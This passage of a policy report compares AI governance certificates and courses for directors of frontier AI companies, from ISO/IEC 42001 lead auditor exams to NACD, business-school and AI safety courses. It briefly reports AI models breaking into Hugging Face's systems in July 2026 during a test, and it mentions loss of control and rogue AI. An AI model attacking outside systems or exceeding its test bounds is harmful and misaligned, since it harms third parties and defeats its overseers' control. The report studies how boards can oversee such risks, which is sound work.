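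Auditors cannot certify under ISO/IEC 42001 that a model is safe, because they gather evidence and judge how far a company meets the audit criteria, and the standard sets no threshold of danger to measure a model against. ISO describes the standard's approach as "risk-based, process-oriented". An auditor can confirm that a developer tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, that the right person read the results and that somebody acted on them. Audit teams can also bring technical experts and verify some things for themselves.

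### PECB's exam for lead auditors

PECB, based in Montreal, trains and certifies people in ISO standards and holds ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation from three bodies. Its 2024 *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* contains an unusually detailed exam blueprint. The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions, each with three options. Some stand alone, and others come in groups of five about a short scenario.

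| Domain | Questions | Share of exam | Highest skill tested, according to PECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles and concepts of an AI management system | 12 | 15% | Analysis |
| 2. Requirements of the standard | 8 | 10% | Analysis |
| 3. Audit concepts and principles | 16 | 20% | Evaluation |
| 4. Preparing an audit | 9 | 11.25% | Analysis |
| 5. Conducting an audit | 19 | 23.75% | Evaluation |
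| 6. Closing an audit | 7 | 8.75% | Analysis |
| 7. Managing an audit programme | 9 | 11.25% | Evaluation |

Domain 1 contains nearly all the general material on AI. Candidates learn to tell machine learning from deep learning, describe the life cycle of an AI system and recognise ethical principles. They also study how certification works. Domain 2 covers the clauses and annexes of the standard. The remaining 60 questions are on how to plan an audit, run an opening meeting, take samples, write a report and follow up.

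PECB classes 44 of the questions, all in the auditing domains, as tests of evaluation, a level of Bloom's taxonomy above that of most IAPP questions. But candidates only choose among listed answers, as in the AIGP. PECB also has essay exams, in which an examiner reads the candidate's reasoning, but its *Exam Rules and Policies* says PECB is gradually converting them to multiple choice.

Candidates may bring a printed copy of the standard, their course materials and notes, and a dictionary. This is sensible because auditors have the standard with them at work, but a correct answer in domain 2 may show only that the candidate can find the right clause in time.

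Candidates can sit the exam without taking the course. The five-day course has much the same balance of topics as the exam. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* page, participants spend the first day on AI management systems and the standard, spend the next three on auditing, and sit the exam on the fifth.

### Passing without the AI questions

The pass mark is 70%, or 56 correct answers out of 80. PECB applies it to the whole exam and gives no minimum for any domain in its handbook or exam rules. A candidate could therefore pass by answering 56 of the 60 audit questions correctly, even with every question on AI and on the standard wrong. Few people are likely to pass in exactly this way, since it would take 93% on the audit questions.

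With three options per question, a candidate who guesses at all 20 questions in domains 1 and 2 can expect to get six or seven right. They would then need 49 or 50 of the 60 audit questions, about 82%, to pass. An experienced information security auditor might well manage that in an open-book exam, because sampling, opening meetings and audit reports vary little from one ISO standard to the next.

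Having three options per question also makes the 70% pass mark easier to reach than it looks. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a candidate who knows the answers to 44 of the 80 questions (55%) and guesses the other 36 can expect to guess 12 correctly, for a total of 56, which is the pass mark. With four options per question, the candidate would have to know 48 answers.

Candidates who fail can retake the exam as often as they like, but the waiting time grows from 15 days after the first failure to 12 months after the fourth, according to PECB's *Exam Results* page. People who took the course get one free retake. PECB also tells candidates who fail which domains they did badly in.

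### Company A and its missing version numbers

In a sample scenario in the handbook, auditors carry out stage 1 of a certification audit of Company A, which specialises in "AI solutions". At this stage they mainly check the company's documents and whether it is ready. In stage 2 they check whether it does what the documents describe.

John's team reads Company A's strategy and policies, then its AI risk management documents, then its procedures and forms. Some documents lack version numbers and approval dates. The team inspects the site, including the use of personal protective equipment, but does not examine the company's technology thoroughly. At the end, the team presents its conclusions to the company orally.

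Five questions follow. Did the audit take place in the right location? If the company does not supply the missing details before stage 2, is that a minor nonconformity, a major one or an opportunity for improvement? Should the team have put its conclusions in writing? Has it seen enough to prepare the details of the audit? Did it read the documents in a sensible order?

These are fair things to ask an auditor. A missing approval date may mean that nobody approved the policy, and a director judging OpenAI's restart needed this kind of information about the safety framework. But the candidate never learns what Company A's AI does. It might sort parcels or design proteins. The team reads how the company identifies and reduces its AI risks, and the candidate only has to say whether the team did so in the right order. The questions would need very little editing to fit a scenario about food safety.

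PECB expects candidates to apply the principle of "the benefit of the doubt", which in this kind of audit generally means that an auditor who finds no evidence of a failing does not record one. That rule is reasonable for paperwork, but it could mislead a director of a frontier AI company, because a test that finds no dangerous ability in a model may have been too weak to detect one.

Other parts of the syllabus would help with the same problem. Candidates study detection risk, the chance that an audit misses a fault, and learn to check one piece of evidence against another. A director could usefully ask whether a capability evaluation might have missed something and whether other evidence supports its result. PECB teaches these ideas for audit evidence, though, and leaves certificate holders to apply them to capability evaluations themselves.

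For that reason the exam gets level 1 on the limits of safety evidence. It also gets level 1 on the other four subjects of the yardstick, mostly because candidates must know in outline the standard's clauses and annexes, which have headings on societal impact, testing, deployment, leadership and incidents. The AIGP has the same five scores, but its syllabus at least lists misalignment as a risk, while PECB's lists no particular harm from AI.

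### What the title "lead auditor" means

PECB grants candidates who pass its Lead Auditor exam one of four titles, depending on their experience, so passing the exam is not enough to become a Lead Auditor.

| Title | Work experience | Audit experience |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional Auditor | None | None |
| Auditor | 2 years, including 1 in AI | 200 hours |
| Lead Auditor | 5 years, including 2 in AI | 300 hours |
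| Senior Lead Auditor | 10 years, including 7 in AI | 1,000 hours |

A company director who had never audited anything could pass the exam, become a Provisional Auditor, and truthfully write "passed the ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor exam" on a CV.

The higher PECB titles are better evidence of experience than the AIGP. PECB checks the candidate's log of audit hours and asks for two references from people who have worked with the candidate, excluding relatives and anyone the candidate supervises. Three hundred hours is about eight weeks of full-time work, and internal audits count. One condition has become looser, at least in its wording. In its 2024 handbook, PECB asked for years of experience in "AI management", but it now asks only for experience in AI, which a machine-learning engineer could have without any experience in risk management.

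In 2024, a candidate who did not take the course paid $1,000 for the exam and $500 for the application. The certification lasts three years, during which holders pay $120 a year and must continue their training. PECB can revoke it for a breach of its code of ethics, a sanction that the IAPP's AIGP handbook does not include.

BSI, the British national standards body, uses the term "lead auditor" differently from PECB. Its first level, a practitioner qualification, has no formal prerequisites, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification* (2024). Someone with no experience could therefore hold a BSI qualification with "Lead Auditor" in its name, while PECB would call the same person provisional. The practitioner qualification takes seven days in a classroom, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification* page, and covers auditing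 and ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and terms. Participants must finish all the parts, including exams, within three years. Two further levels add advanced auditing and practical application.

DNV, a Norwegian certification company, offers a course called *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System Auditor/Lead Auditor Training*. Participants should already know the standard's requirements and terms, which they can learn in a foundation course, and the usual "plan, do, check, act" cycle for improving a process. DNV doesn't mention an exam or work experience in its course description.

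A nominating committee would have to ask which of these a candidate had, because the same title could mean five years of work and 300 hours of audits, seven days of classes with exams, or attendance at a course for which the provider describes no exam.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the auditors' own competence

PECB states that its certifications are not a licence. The certification body, which is the firm that issues certificates to companies, decides whom to send on an audit. It must follow the rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of every kind of management system. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

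ISO/IEC 42006, the newer standard, makes the certification body responsible for the competence of its auditors and of the people who decide on certificates. Both groups must understand AI as well as auditing. A body that follows the rule should not rely on an auditor who barely passed PECB's exam by guessing at the AI questions, or should at least pair that auditor with someone who knows AI. But the standard still concerns competence to audit a management system, so an audit team could satisfy it without anyone who could judge whether testers had tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous capability from a frontier model.

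Training providers may take a while to catch up. DNV still refers on its course page to a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 from 2023.

### Which AI companies hold a certificate

Several of the largest AI companies have certificates, and most of those with a public date obtained them before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and said it was the first major cloud provider to have one. Manfra (2024) announced Google's on 18 December in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier laboratories to be certified. Microsoft (2025) had one for its Copilot assistant by March 2025. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists ISO/IEC 42001 without a starting date.

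| Company | Published scope | Certifier, where named |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | |
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system"; no products named in the announcement | Schellman |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Mastermind |
| Microsoft, second certificate | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind |
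| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as producer and provider | |

A company's absence from the table, Meta's or xAI's for example, is not evidence that it has no certificate.

Most of these scopes list things that customers buy. Google's includes the Gemini app but does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. Anthropic's announcement is more general, though Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products. A director cannot tell from these descriptions whether the scope includes models that the company uses only internally, where some of the catastrophic risks first arise.

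OpenAI's wording is the broadest, since it covers models as well as products and includes the company's role as a producer of AI, but it is unclear whether it covers an unreleased model in an internal cyberattack test. The page also gives no starting date for the certificate, so it may or may not have been in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Even if it was, the break-in would not prove that the auditors had made a mistake, because they certify that a company has a system for managing its risks, and a company with such a system can still have a serious incident.

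Anthropic said it hoped the certificate would give the public further assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety". It also said the certification builds on earlier work, including its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not say that the auditors had examined the policy's thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Certifiers themselves may claim less. EY CertifyPoint, which certifies Google Cloud under the quality management standard ISO 9001, writes that because such assessments rely on samples, its certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. ISO 9001 is a different standard from ISO/IEC 42001, but auditors of AI management systems also work from samples. None of the published scopes above mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a board cannot tell from the certificate alone whether anyone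 examined those risks.

### What an audit could do for a board

The standard is still of some use to a frontier developer, mostly because it creates records that other people can check. After the June warning at OpenAI, for example, a working management system would have held one document naming who was authorized to let the evaluation continue and another showing what they did. An internal auditor could compare the two and report any difference. If staff had broken the procedure, the company would have to take corrective action, which ISO/IEC define as action to eliminate the cause of a failure and prevent it from happening again, and a director could ask to see what had been done.

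Management review also helps because it requires senior managers to examine how the system is working at planned intervals, even when nobody is asking about it. External auditors return too, normally once a year for a surveillance audit and every three years for recertification. A company that lets its procedures lapse after certification risks losing its certificate.

A developer could get much more from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit by including its safety framework in it. The developer would use the framework's capability thresholds as its risk criteria, list halting training among its risk treatments, and include internal models in the scope. The auditors could then check whether the company had stopped training when its own rules required it. This would be useful because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and outside directors have few independent ways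 to find out whether management does. The auditors would still accept the company's thresholds, however high they were.

The auditors might also arrive too late. OpenAI restarted its large training run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold, and an auditor who comes once a year would have read about that decision months afterwards. To get a check before the restart, the board would have had to send in the company's internal auditors or pay for a special visit.

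## AI courses made for company directors

Directors' associations, business schools and a software company now sell AI courses to help directors judge what management tells them about a company's controls, whereas privacy officers and auditors learn to run or check those controls. Most of the directors' courses take a few days and cost several thousand dollars. A law about directors could more naturally name one of these courses than the AIGP or a lead auditor's title.

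### NACD's certificate with Carnegie Mellon

NACD's *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program* is the obvious American candidate. NACD is the National Association of Corporate Directors, which has more than 24,000 members. In December 2025, NACD (2025) announced the course with Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon University's school of information systems and public policy. (Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, works in another part of the university.)

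Directors study online at their own pace for 22 hours in total and have six months to finish. The price is $3,995 for NACD's corporate members, $4,495 for individual members and $4,995 for everyone else. There are ten modules:

1. Program overview
2. Enterprise data management fundamentals for AI enablement
3. Aligning data and AI strategy in digital transformation
4. Data-driven decision making
5. Demystifying AI
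6. Overview of data and AI infrastructure for stakeholders
7. Role of the data and AI leader
8. Responsible AI governance
9. Securing AI: ensuring resilience, reliability, and trustworthiness
10. Putting the pieces together

Four of the ten modules (2, 3, 4 and 6) cover data, infrastructure and strategy, and module 7 covers the executive in charge of them. This emphasis probably comes from Heinz College's programme for chief data and AI officers, which NACD drew on for the course. It suits a retailer with customer records in six incompatible databases, whose AI projects will fail without better data. At a frontier developer, the engineers know far more about data than the board ever will, and directors have harder questions to ask.

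Modules 8 and 9 come closest to covering catastrophic risk. If all ten modules are equally long, these two take up 4.4 of the 22 hours. NACD promises that module 8 will teach directors to oversee AI with accountability, transparency and fairness. Accountability would help with the restart at OpenAI, where outsiders could not tell who had made the decision. Fairness usually concerns how a system treats different groups of people, for example when they apply for loans, and has little to do with a cyberattack.

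Module 9 sounds more promising, since it is supposed to give directors tools "to ensure AI systems are safe and reliable". But companies usually secure a system to protect it from outsiders and keep it running, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models were themselves the attackers. "Ensure" is also too strong a word for frontier models, because tests can miss a dangerous ability.

The course gets level 1 on all five subjects of the yardstick because NACD's published description doesn't require any of them. A Carnegie Mellon lecturer could still easily discuss them under the heading of safety or reliability.

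### NACD already has a better exam

Directors who complete the modules take a final exam, and the fee includes two attempts. NACD says the exam demonstrates "competency mastery of AI oversight", but its course page does not state the pass mark, the number or type of questions, or whether the certificate expires. A nominating committee therefore cannot tell from the page how much a director had to know to pass.

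NACD publishes much more about the NACD Directorship Certification, its general credential for individual directors. According to NACD's handbook (2025), the exam is based on a job-task analysis (also called a practice analysis). Candidates take it at a test centre or at home under remote supervision. Those who fail must wait 30 days to retake it, and after a third failure they must wait a year and pay $1,500 to reapply. Holders renew every two years by earning 32 credits, of which the AI certificate could supply 22.

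Candidates in that exam must also act as a board. In the practice cases that NACD (2021) published, they have 95 minutes to work through ten cases, each with three or four steps. At every step they receive new facts and select all the actions a board should take at that point, and they cannot go back. Appropriate actions earn points, while unnecessary ones and those outside the board's role lose points.

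In the second step of one practice case, a board member hears a rumour that a rival wants to invest heavily in competing products. A candidate earns a point for asking management for financial scenarios. The candidate loses a point for ordering the chief executive to change the sales organisation, because that is management's job. The candidate also loses a point for hiring an outside consultant before the board has established the basic facts.

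NACD could easily put the restart of a training run into this format. It might reveal the break-in in the first step, the warning that staff had dismissed in the second, and some encouraging results from smaller runs in the third. Candidates would lose points for approving the restart too early or for trying to redesign the monitoring themselves. This would come close to level 3, although the scoring covers candidates' actions but not their reasons.

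The answer key would need to be written carefully, because a director who learned from the rumour case to hold back on using outside experts might hesitate to commission an outside safety test, one of the few ways the board of a frontier AI company can check what management tells it. NACD does not mention cases of this kind in its description of the AI certificate's exam.

### Robodebt and the six-hour course

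The Governance Institute of Australia publishes more of its rules, and they are lenient. Its *AI Governance, Risk and Oversight* (2026) is a six-hour course with no entry requirements. The institute designed it mainly for governance professionals, who prepare board papers, keep minutes and advise directors. It calls these professionals "experienced" but places the course at the "emerging" level of its own framework, where people still seek guidance from colleagues case by case.

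Participants must score 75% on a multiple-choice quiz, which they can take as often as they like. The course outline does not give the number of questions. If there were 20, each with four options, someone who knew ten answers and guessed the rest would need at least five correct guesses to pass, a chance of about 8%. If they learned nothing between attempts, their chance of passing at least once would be about 15% with two attempts and over 50% with nine.

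Participants also write a short response to a case study. The course software then shows them suggested answers, and nobody marks the response. This is a reasonable way to make people think, but it gives outsiders no evidence of how well participants did.

The case is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment of debts that many of them did not owe. The Governance Institute of Australia attributes the harm to failures of legal authority, accountability, transparency and ethical conduct. It argues that an organisation recreates those conditions when it approves a use of AI without checking that it is lawful, naming who is accountable and giving people a way to escalate concerns.

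Much of that applies to frontier developers. When a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity at OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff let the test continue. A director who had studied Robodebt would ask whether the staff had the authority to make that decision, and whether their concern could have reached someone more senior.

But Robodebt's software made a simple calculation as designed, whereas developers have to test a frontier model to find out what it can do. Robodebt also did its damage one debt notice at a time, so the government could prevent further harm by ending the notices. A single catastrophic incident may leave no time for that. A director who knew only Robodebt might look for approved but unlawful uses of AI and miss dangerous abilities that its developers didn't intend.

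The course has a unit on agentic AI, which the IAPP's summary of its latest syllabus changes doesn't mention. In that unit, the institute acknowledges that agents raise accountability questions that existing governance frameworks are poorly suited to answering.

### Four days at INSEAD, two in Singapore or Sydney

Several business schools teach directors in person, at very different prices. INSEAD, near Paris, runs a four-day course and describes its contents in *Steering board governance in an AI-driven world*. The June 2026 intake costs €11,600, according to INSEAD's *AI for Boards* page. Applicants need at least a year of board experience, because much of the teaching is role-play, simulations and exchanges between participants.

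That requirement probably improves the discussion, but it concerns boards in general, so a year on the board of a family hotel business would satisfy it. INSEAD mentions no exam and awards its certificate "on completion of the programme", which makes it a certificate of completion by the definitions used here. The course is the most expensive in this comparison and among those with the least published information about assessment.

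INSEAD also offers to teach directors to assess "AI capabilities", a phrase that could mislead a frontier developer's nominating committee. INSEAD uses it to mean an organisation's ability to use AI, including whether it has the right structure and governance. In a safety framework, a capability is something the model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in other people's software. A director could therefore complete INSEAD's kind of assessment without ever having seen one of a model's capabilities.

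Singapore Management University's *AI Governance* is a two-day module developed with the Singapore Institute of Directors and the Singapore Computer Society. It costs S$3,500 for members of either body and S$3,900 for others, before tax. The syllabus covers generative AI, its effects on business and jobs, ethics and compliance, and the risks of adopting the technology early. The university mentions no exam.

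The AI module is an elective in a larger programme for directors. Participants earn a certificate after modules 1 to 3 and an accredited diploma after modules 1 to 6. The AI module is not one of these six, so participants can earn the diploma without studying AI governance. The module next runs on 29 and 30 March 2027.

In Sydney, UNSW's *AI for Board Directors* also lasts two days and costs A$3,950. The university counts 18 hours of learning, including preparation and reading. One of the eight topics covers risk management and responsible AI. The others include business cases, law, the workforce and the difficulties of introducing AI. UNSW lists "individual assessment instruments" among its teaching methods but doesn't explain what they are. Those who complete the course receive a digital badge.

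### Diligent's certification

Diligent, which sells governance software, offers an online course called the *AI Ethics & Board Oversight Certification*. The course takes about 15 hours, and participants need at least 70% in the final exam, according to Diligent's listing on a digital badge site. It cost $3,500 when Diligent launched it in 2023.

Its four parts cover ethics and compliance, artificial intelligence, aligning the two, and AI governance and oversight. Diligent developed them with the Volkov Law Group, whose head, Michael Volkov, said at the launch that the training should start discussions about "bias, accountability, reliability, and access, among other things". These are sensible subjects for a company that uses AI to choose job applicants.

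One of the 13 listed speakers is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that works on catastrophic risk. He may well discuss the subject in his part of the course, but Diligent does not include it in the learning objectives, so the course gets no credit for it here. A nominating committee would learn more from asking a certificate holder what Hendrycks taught than from the certificate.

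Diligent calls the credential a certification but mentions neither renewal nor a procedure for withdrawing it, so this report classes it as a certificate programme. A director who passed in autumn 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, could still list the credential today.

### One certificate for the whole board

NACD also sells a two-hour workshop for entire boards, *AI Strategy and Governance*. The company, rather than any individual director, receives the certificate of completion. Another NACD listing, *AI Governance Workshop*, gives the length as two to three hours and includes the option of a 60- to 90-minute briefing.

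The two-hour workshop has seven learning objectives, including ethics, competitive strategy, disclosure and directors' duties. That leaves about 17 minutes for each. NACD intends it to supplement the directors' own study, and says the programme affirms "collective, not individual, governance readiness".

There is a good argument for training a board together. One objective is to agree who has the right to decide what, which directors cannot do by watching videos alone. A board that spends two hours deciding which training runs must be brought to it could do more for safety than one director who studies for 22 hours. The board would not need a certificate to get that benefit.

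The certificate is very weak evidence about any individual director. NACD mentions no test, and does not state how many directors must attend or what happens to the certificate when those directors leave. A company could replace most of its board within two years and still display it. On a four-member safety committee, one member might have followed the whole two-hour session and another might have ignored it, yet both would vote on whether to restart a training run.

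NACD suggests that companies mention the certificate in their proxy statements, the documents that listed American companies send to shareholders before a vote. Shareholders elect directors as individuals, so a collective certificate doesn't help them compare candidates. It also makes it harder to hold one person responsible, because no individual director has claimed to understand AI. Diligent also supplies wording for proxy statements, but its wording refers to a named director who passed an exam.

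### The course that simulates a crisis at OpenAI

Of the courses for directors, Cambridge Judge Business School's *AI Governance for Boards and CXOs* comes closest to addressing a frontier developer's problems. The three-day course is for directors and senior executives and costs £5,000 plus tax. The school's *3 new AI (artificial intelligence) programmes in Executive Education* listed the first run for 15 to 17 July 2026, and the next starts on 30 November.

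In the second of six modules, participants play decision-makers who govern AI development. They must weigh safety against speed and decide whether to cooperate with competitors. OpenAI's board faced much the same trade-off in August 2026, when every week on hold set the company back and rivals were still training their own models.

The fourth module simulates the crisis on OpenAI's board, using a Harvard Business School case. The board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. The case is useful for anyone who thinks a board's formal powers are enough, because the directors had the power to remove him but could not make the decision last. Participants make decisions under pressure with incomplete information, then redesign the company's governance. However, the crisis was about people and trust, and a participant could work through it without reading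 any model evaluation results.

In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Securing the Future* (2026), Matthew Grimes, who directs the course, recommends "possibilistic" thinking, which suits rare disasters. He wants directors to ask first what is possible, even when nobody can estimate its likelihood, because a board that asks only how likely an outcome is tends to discard the unlikely ones. His historical example is the banks that passed every prudential test before 2008 and then failed because of exposures the tests had missed.

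This could help a director who hears that a model "probably" cannot escape its test environment. It is less help when the board must then decide how much evidence would justify going ahead, given that almost any disaster is possible in some sense. The Cambridge syllabus does not mention capability thresholds or safety margins, which frontier developers use to make that decision.

The course gets level 2 for decisions to train, pause, use internally or release, because the syllabus names the governing of AI development and the trade-off between safety and speed. This is slightly generous, since the syllabus lists no conditions for a halt. The other four subjects stay at level 1. The syllabus mentions information rights and escalation, but not the board's powers to stop work or commission outside tests. Level 3 would require someone to score participants' decisions in the simulations, and Cambridge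 Judge Business School mentions no exam or marking. The faculty-led assessment it offers is of gaps in each participant's organisation.

Other recent courses are more conventional. The Corporate Governance Institute in Dublin launched a Diploma in AI Governance in July 2026, with ten modules and 30 contact hours. The institute lists its main subjects as AI literacy, risk, data governance, board oversight and compliance (Corporate Governance Institute, 2026). *Director Education Opportunities* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, was updated in July and lists dozens of courses and events. Among those with fixed dates, only *Digital and AI Transformation for Boards* has AI in its title. The Swiss business school IMD will next hold this course, which covers company performance, digital risks and ethics, on 2 and 3 November.

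NACD has also added several options, including *A Director's Guide to AI*, a nine-hour live course at "basic" level that earns credits for attendance. But its autumn 2026 catalogue, *AI Governance Education*, contains no course on frontier models. None of these providers names catastrophic risk in a published syllabus for a course that runs before the end of 2026.

### The courses side by side

"Not stated" in the table means that the provider gives no rule in its published description of the course.

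| Course | Length | Assessment | Pass rule | Renewal | Coverage level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD and Carnegie Mellon | 22 hours | Final exam, two attempts included | Pass mark not stated | Not stated | 1 on all five subjects |
| NACD, whole board | 2 hours | Not stated | Completion | Not stated | 1 on all five |
| Governance Institute of Australia | 6 hours | Multiple-choice quiz; unmarked case response | 75%, unlimited attempts | Not stated | 1 on all five |
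| Diligent | About 15 hours | Final exam | 70% | Not stated | 1 on all five |
| INSEAD | 4 days | Not stated | Completion | Not stated | 1 on all five |
| Singapore Management University | 2 days | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1 on all five |
| UNSW | 2 days; 18 hours with preparation | Unexplained "assessment instruments" | Completion | Not stated | 1 on all five |
| Cambridge Judge Business School | 3 days | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 2 on decisions, 1 on the other four |

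The rows of 1s make the courses look more alike than they are. A heading such as "risk management and responsible AI" could cover almost anything, and a four-day course has time to cover much more under it than a two-hour one.

The lack of renewal rules is a bigger weakness in AI than it would be in accounting. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework sixteen months after publishing the 2025 version. A director who had studied only that version might be applying thresholds the company had since changed.

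### Written for companies that adopt AI

Nearly all of these courses assume that the director's company buys AI or builds it into its own operations. When the Carnegie Mellon certificate came out, Friso van der Oord of NACD said it would give directors the tools to "oversee AI adoption". Trinity Executive Education's *AI for Boards*, from Dublin, covers the responsible use of AI "within your organisations". A masterclass from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland covers the strategic risks of both investing in AI and failing to engage with it. A frontier developer's board has little need for a warning against ignoring AI and is more likely to need help deciding when to slow down.

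An obvious reason for this choice is demand. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. If eight companies have ten directors each, that is 80 people, or one for every 300 members of NACD. A course on when to halt a training run would therefore have few potential students, while almost every other board now has to oversee some use of AI.

Investors add to the demand. Corporate Board Member's *AI Governance* reports that Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, wants boards of companies that use AI to disclose their role in overseeing it and how directors stay "fully versed" in the subject. A company can cite a director's certificate in that disclosure. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also made AI governance a priority.

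Guides for directors have the same audience as the courses. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) wrote a set with the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). *HTI and AICD's Governance of AI resources for directors* (2024) describes the main guide as practical help for boards that already use AI or plan to deploy it. UTS's *Navigating AI governance* describes the 2026 edition in almost the same words. The set includes a checklist for directors of small businesses and not-for-profits, but none for directors of companies that develop models.

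In a foreword to AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*, Senator Tim Ayres writes that boards are ultimately accountable for the adoption, implementation and outcomes of AI "in their organisations". That covers most of the problem at a bank, but much of the harm that a frontier model could do would fall on people who have no connection with its developer. AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance Snapshot* (2026) lists case studies on companies including Westpac, a bank that trained its senior leaders in AI, and Telstra, a telecommunications company that has a model for governing AI.

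Grimes suggests that directors ask their chief executive which governance questions the company treats as technology questions, and which decisions it has begun to hand over to AI without meaning to. The second question would also be worth asking at a frontier developer, especially if the company lets one model monitor another. But neither question would establish whether a new model had crossed a threshold, or how hard the testers had tried to find out.

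In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published advice for boards about attackers who use frontier models. It wrote the advice with AICD (2026), which explains that these models can find weaknesses quickly and automate parts of a cyberattack. The advice lists opening questions for directors about how well their own organisation would withstand such an attack.

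The subject is urgent for ordinary companies. Louise Petschler, who leads AICD's education and policy work, warns in *Governing AI in the agentic era* that methods once limited to states and well-organised criminals have become much more accessible. Australia's financial regulators have sent boards a similar message. In *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth interprets that message as making AI literacy a precondition for directors to meet their legal duties.

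Such questions could have helped Hugging Face's directors before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into their company's systems. OpenAI's directors needed to ask what their models might do to another company and who could stop them.

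## Courses that do teach catastrophic AI risk

A few other courses do cover how a frontier model might harm outsiders and who could stop it. Two nonprofits and a university run the four best-documented ones. These courses teach future researchers, officials and policy staff, and none was designed for company directors.

### BlueDot Impact's two courses

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit based in London, has run free online courses since 2022. It describes its mission as building "the workforce needed to safely navigate the transition to advanced AI".

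The course closest to a director's work is BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*. It takes about 40 hours, over six days or six weeks (in July 2026 BlueDot still described it as a 25-hour course). Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour small-group discussion led by a teaching fellow who works in AI governance. People have to apply, but they don't need a technical qualification or an earlier course.

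The first unit would be the most useful to a board. According to BlueDot Impact's May 2026 outline, participants study the case for evaluating models, the work of the research organisations METR and Epoch, and a system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model and what safeguards it added). They then do an exercise called "Briefings". Later units cover proposals for governing AI and what happens to governance if AI progress speeds up sharply. In the fifth unit, participants consider five contested questions, including whether frontier development should slow down and who should slow it. In late August, BlueDot Impact still marked three of these questions as work in progress. The sixth unit is about careers.

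BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is shorter and more introductory. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The course lasts 25 hours, and participants meet on Zoom in groups of about eight with a facilitator. BlueDot tells applicants "We don't care about your CV", and recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers.

BlueDot Impact's course outline has sessions on loss of control, biological misuse and authoritarianism. By late September 2026, BlueDot had added a session on responding to the Hugging Face incident of July. Its course has no exam to rewrite, so it can be updated faster than the IAPP's syllabus, which is revised once a year.

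Frequent changes also make the certificate harder to interpret. In April, BlueDot Impact listed four threats as numbered options: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. It allotted 45 minutes to pandemics. If participants chose among the options, as the numbering suggests, two people with the same certificate may have studied different threats.

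### The Center for AI Safety's course

The free *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* from Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety is longer than either of BlueDot's courses. In the 2024 round, participants spent nine weeks on readings and group discussions and four weeks on a project of their own. They spent about five hours a week on the course, or about 65 hours in total.

The second week of content is an overview of catastrophic risks. The course textbook, whose contents are listed alongside the centre's *Featured Projects*, divides these into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It also has a chapter on safety engineering, the methods other industries use to prevent accidents, with a section on rare and extreme events. That would help a director who hears that a developer has trained twenty models without a disaster, because twenty safe runs are weak evidence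 about an accident that might happen once in a hundred.

The centre said in 2024 that it might run an advanced track that skipped the first two weeks of content. Someone on that track could have earned the certificate without attending the week on catastrophic risk, though they would presumably have known the material already.

Participants can choose any project topic related to the course and spend as much time on it as they like. The best projects of 2025 included a rubric for how far to trust benchmark scores, a paper on empowering insiders to ensure AI safety, and a study of a mathematical optimisation method under attack. The first two have obvious uses on a safety committee, but a nominating committee would learn very little from the third, even if it were excellent.

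### A Stanford course with graded work

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Persily, Reich and colleagues (2025) describe a course they taught to Stanford University students in autumn 2025. The course has 20 lectures and no prerequisites, and its teachers come from law, political science and computer science. One of the teachers, Anka Reuel, was a vice chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice.

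Much of the syllabus overlaps with the yardstick. Students read the EU Code and SB 53. One lecture covers safety frameworks, incident response and corporate governance inside AI companies. Another covers how evaluations inform decisions to release a model and why an evaluation may not measure what its designers intended.

Students outside the law school complete three assignments, each worth 30% of the grade, and attendance counts for the remaining 10%. They write a philosophy paper and, in groups of up to three, a policy memo. In the third assignment, the technical governance lab, they choose a capability such as deception or persuasion and identify a risk that matters for policy. They then write a report of 8 to 15 pages in which they criticise the existing tests and design a better one. Testing the design on real models earns bonus credit.

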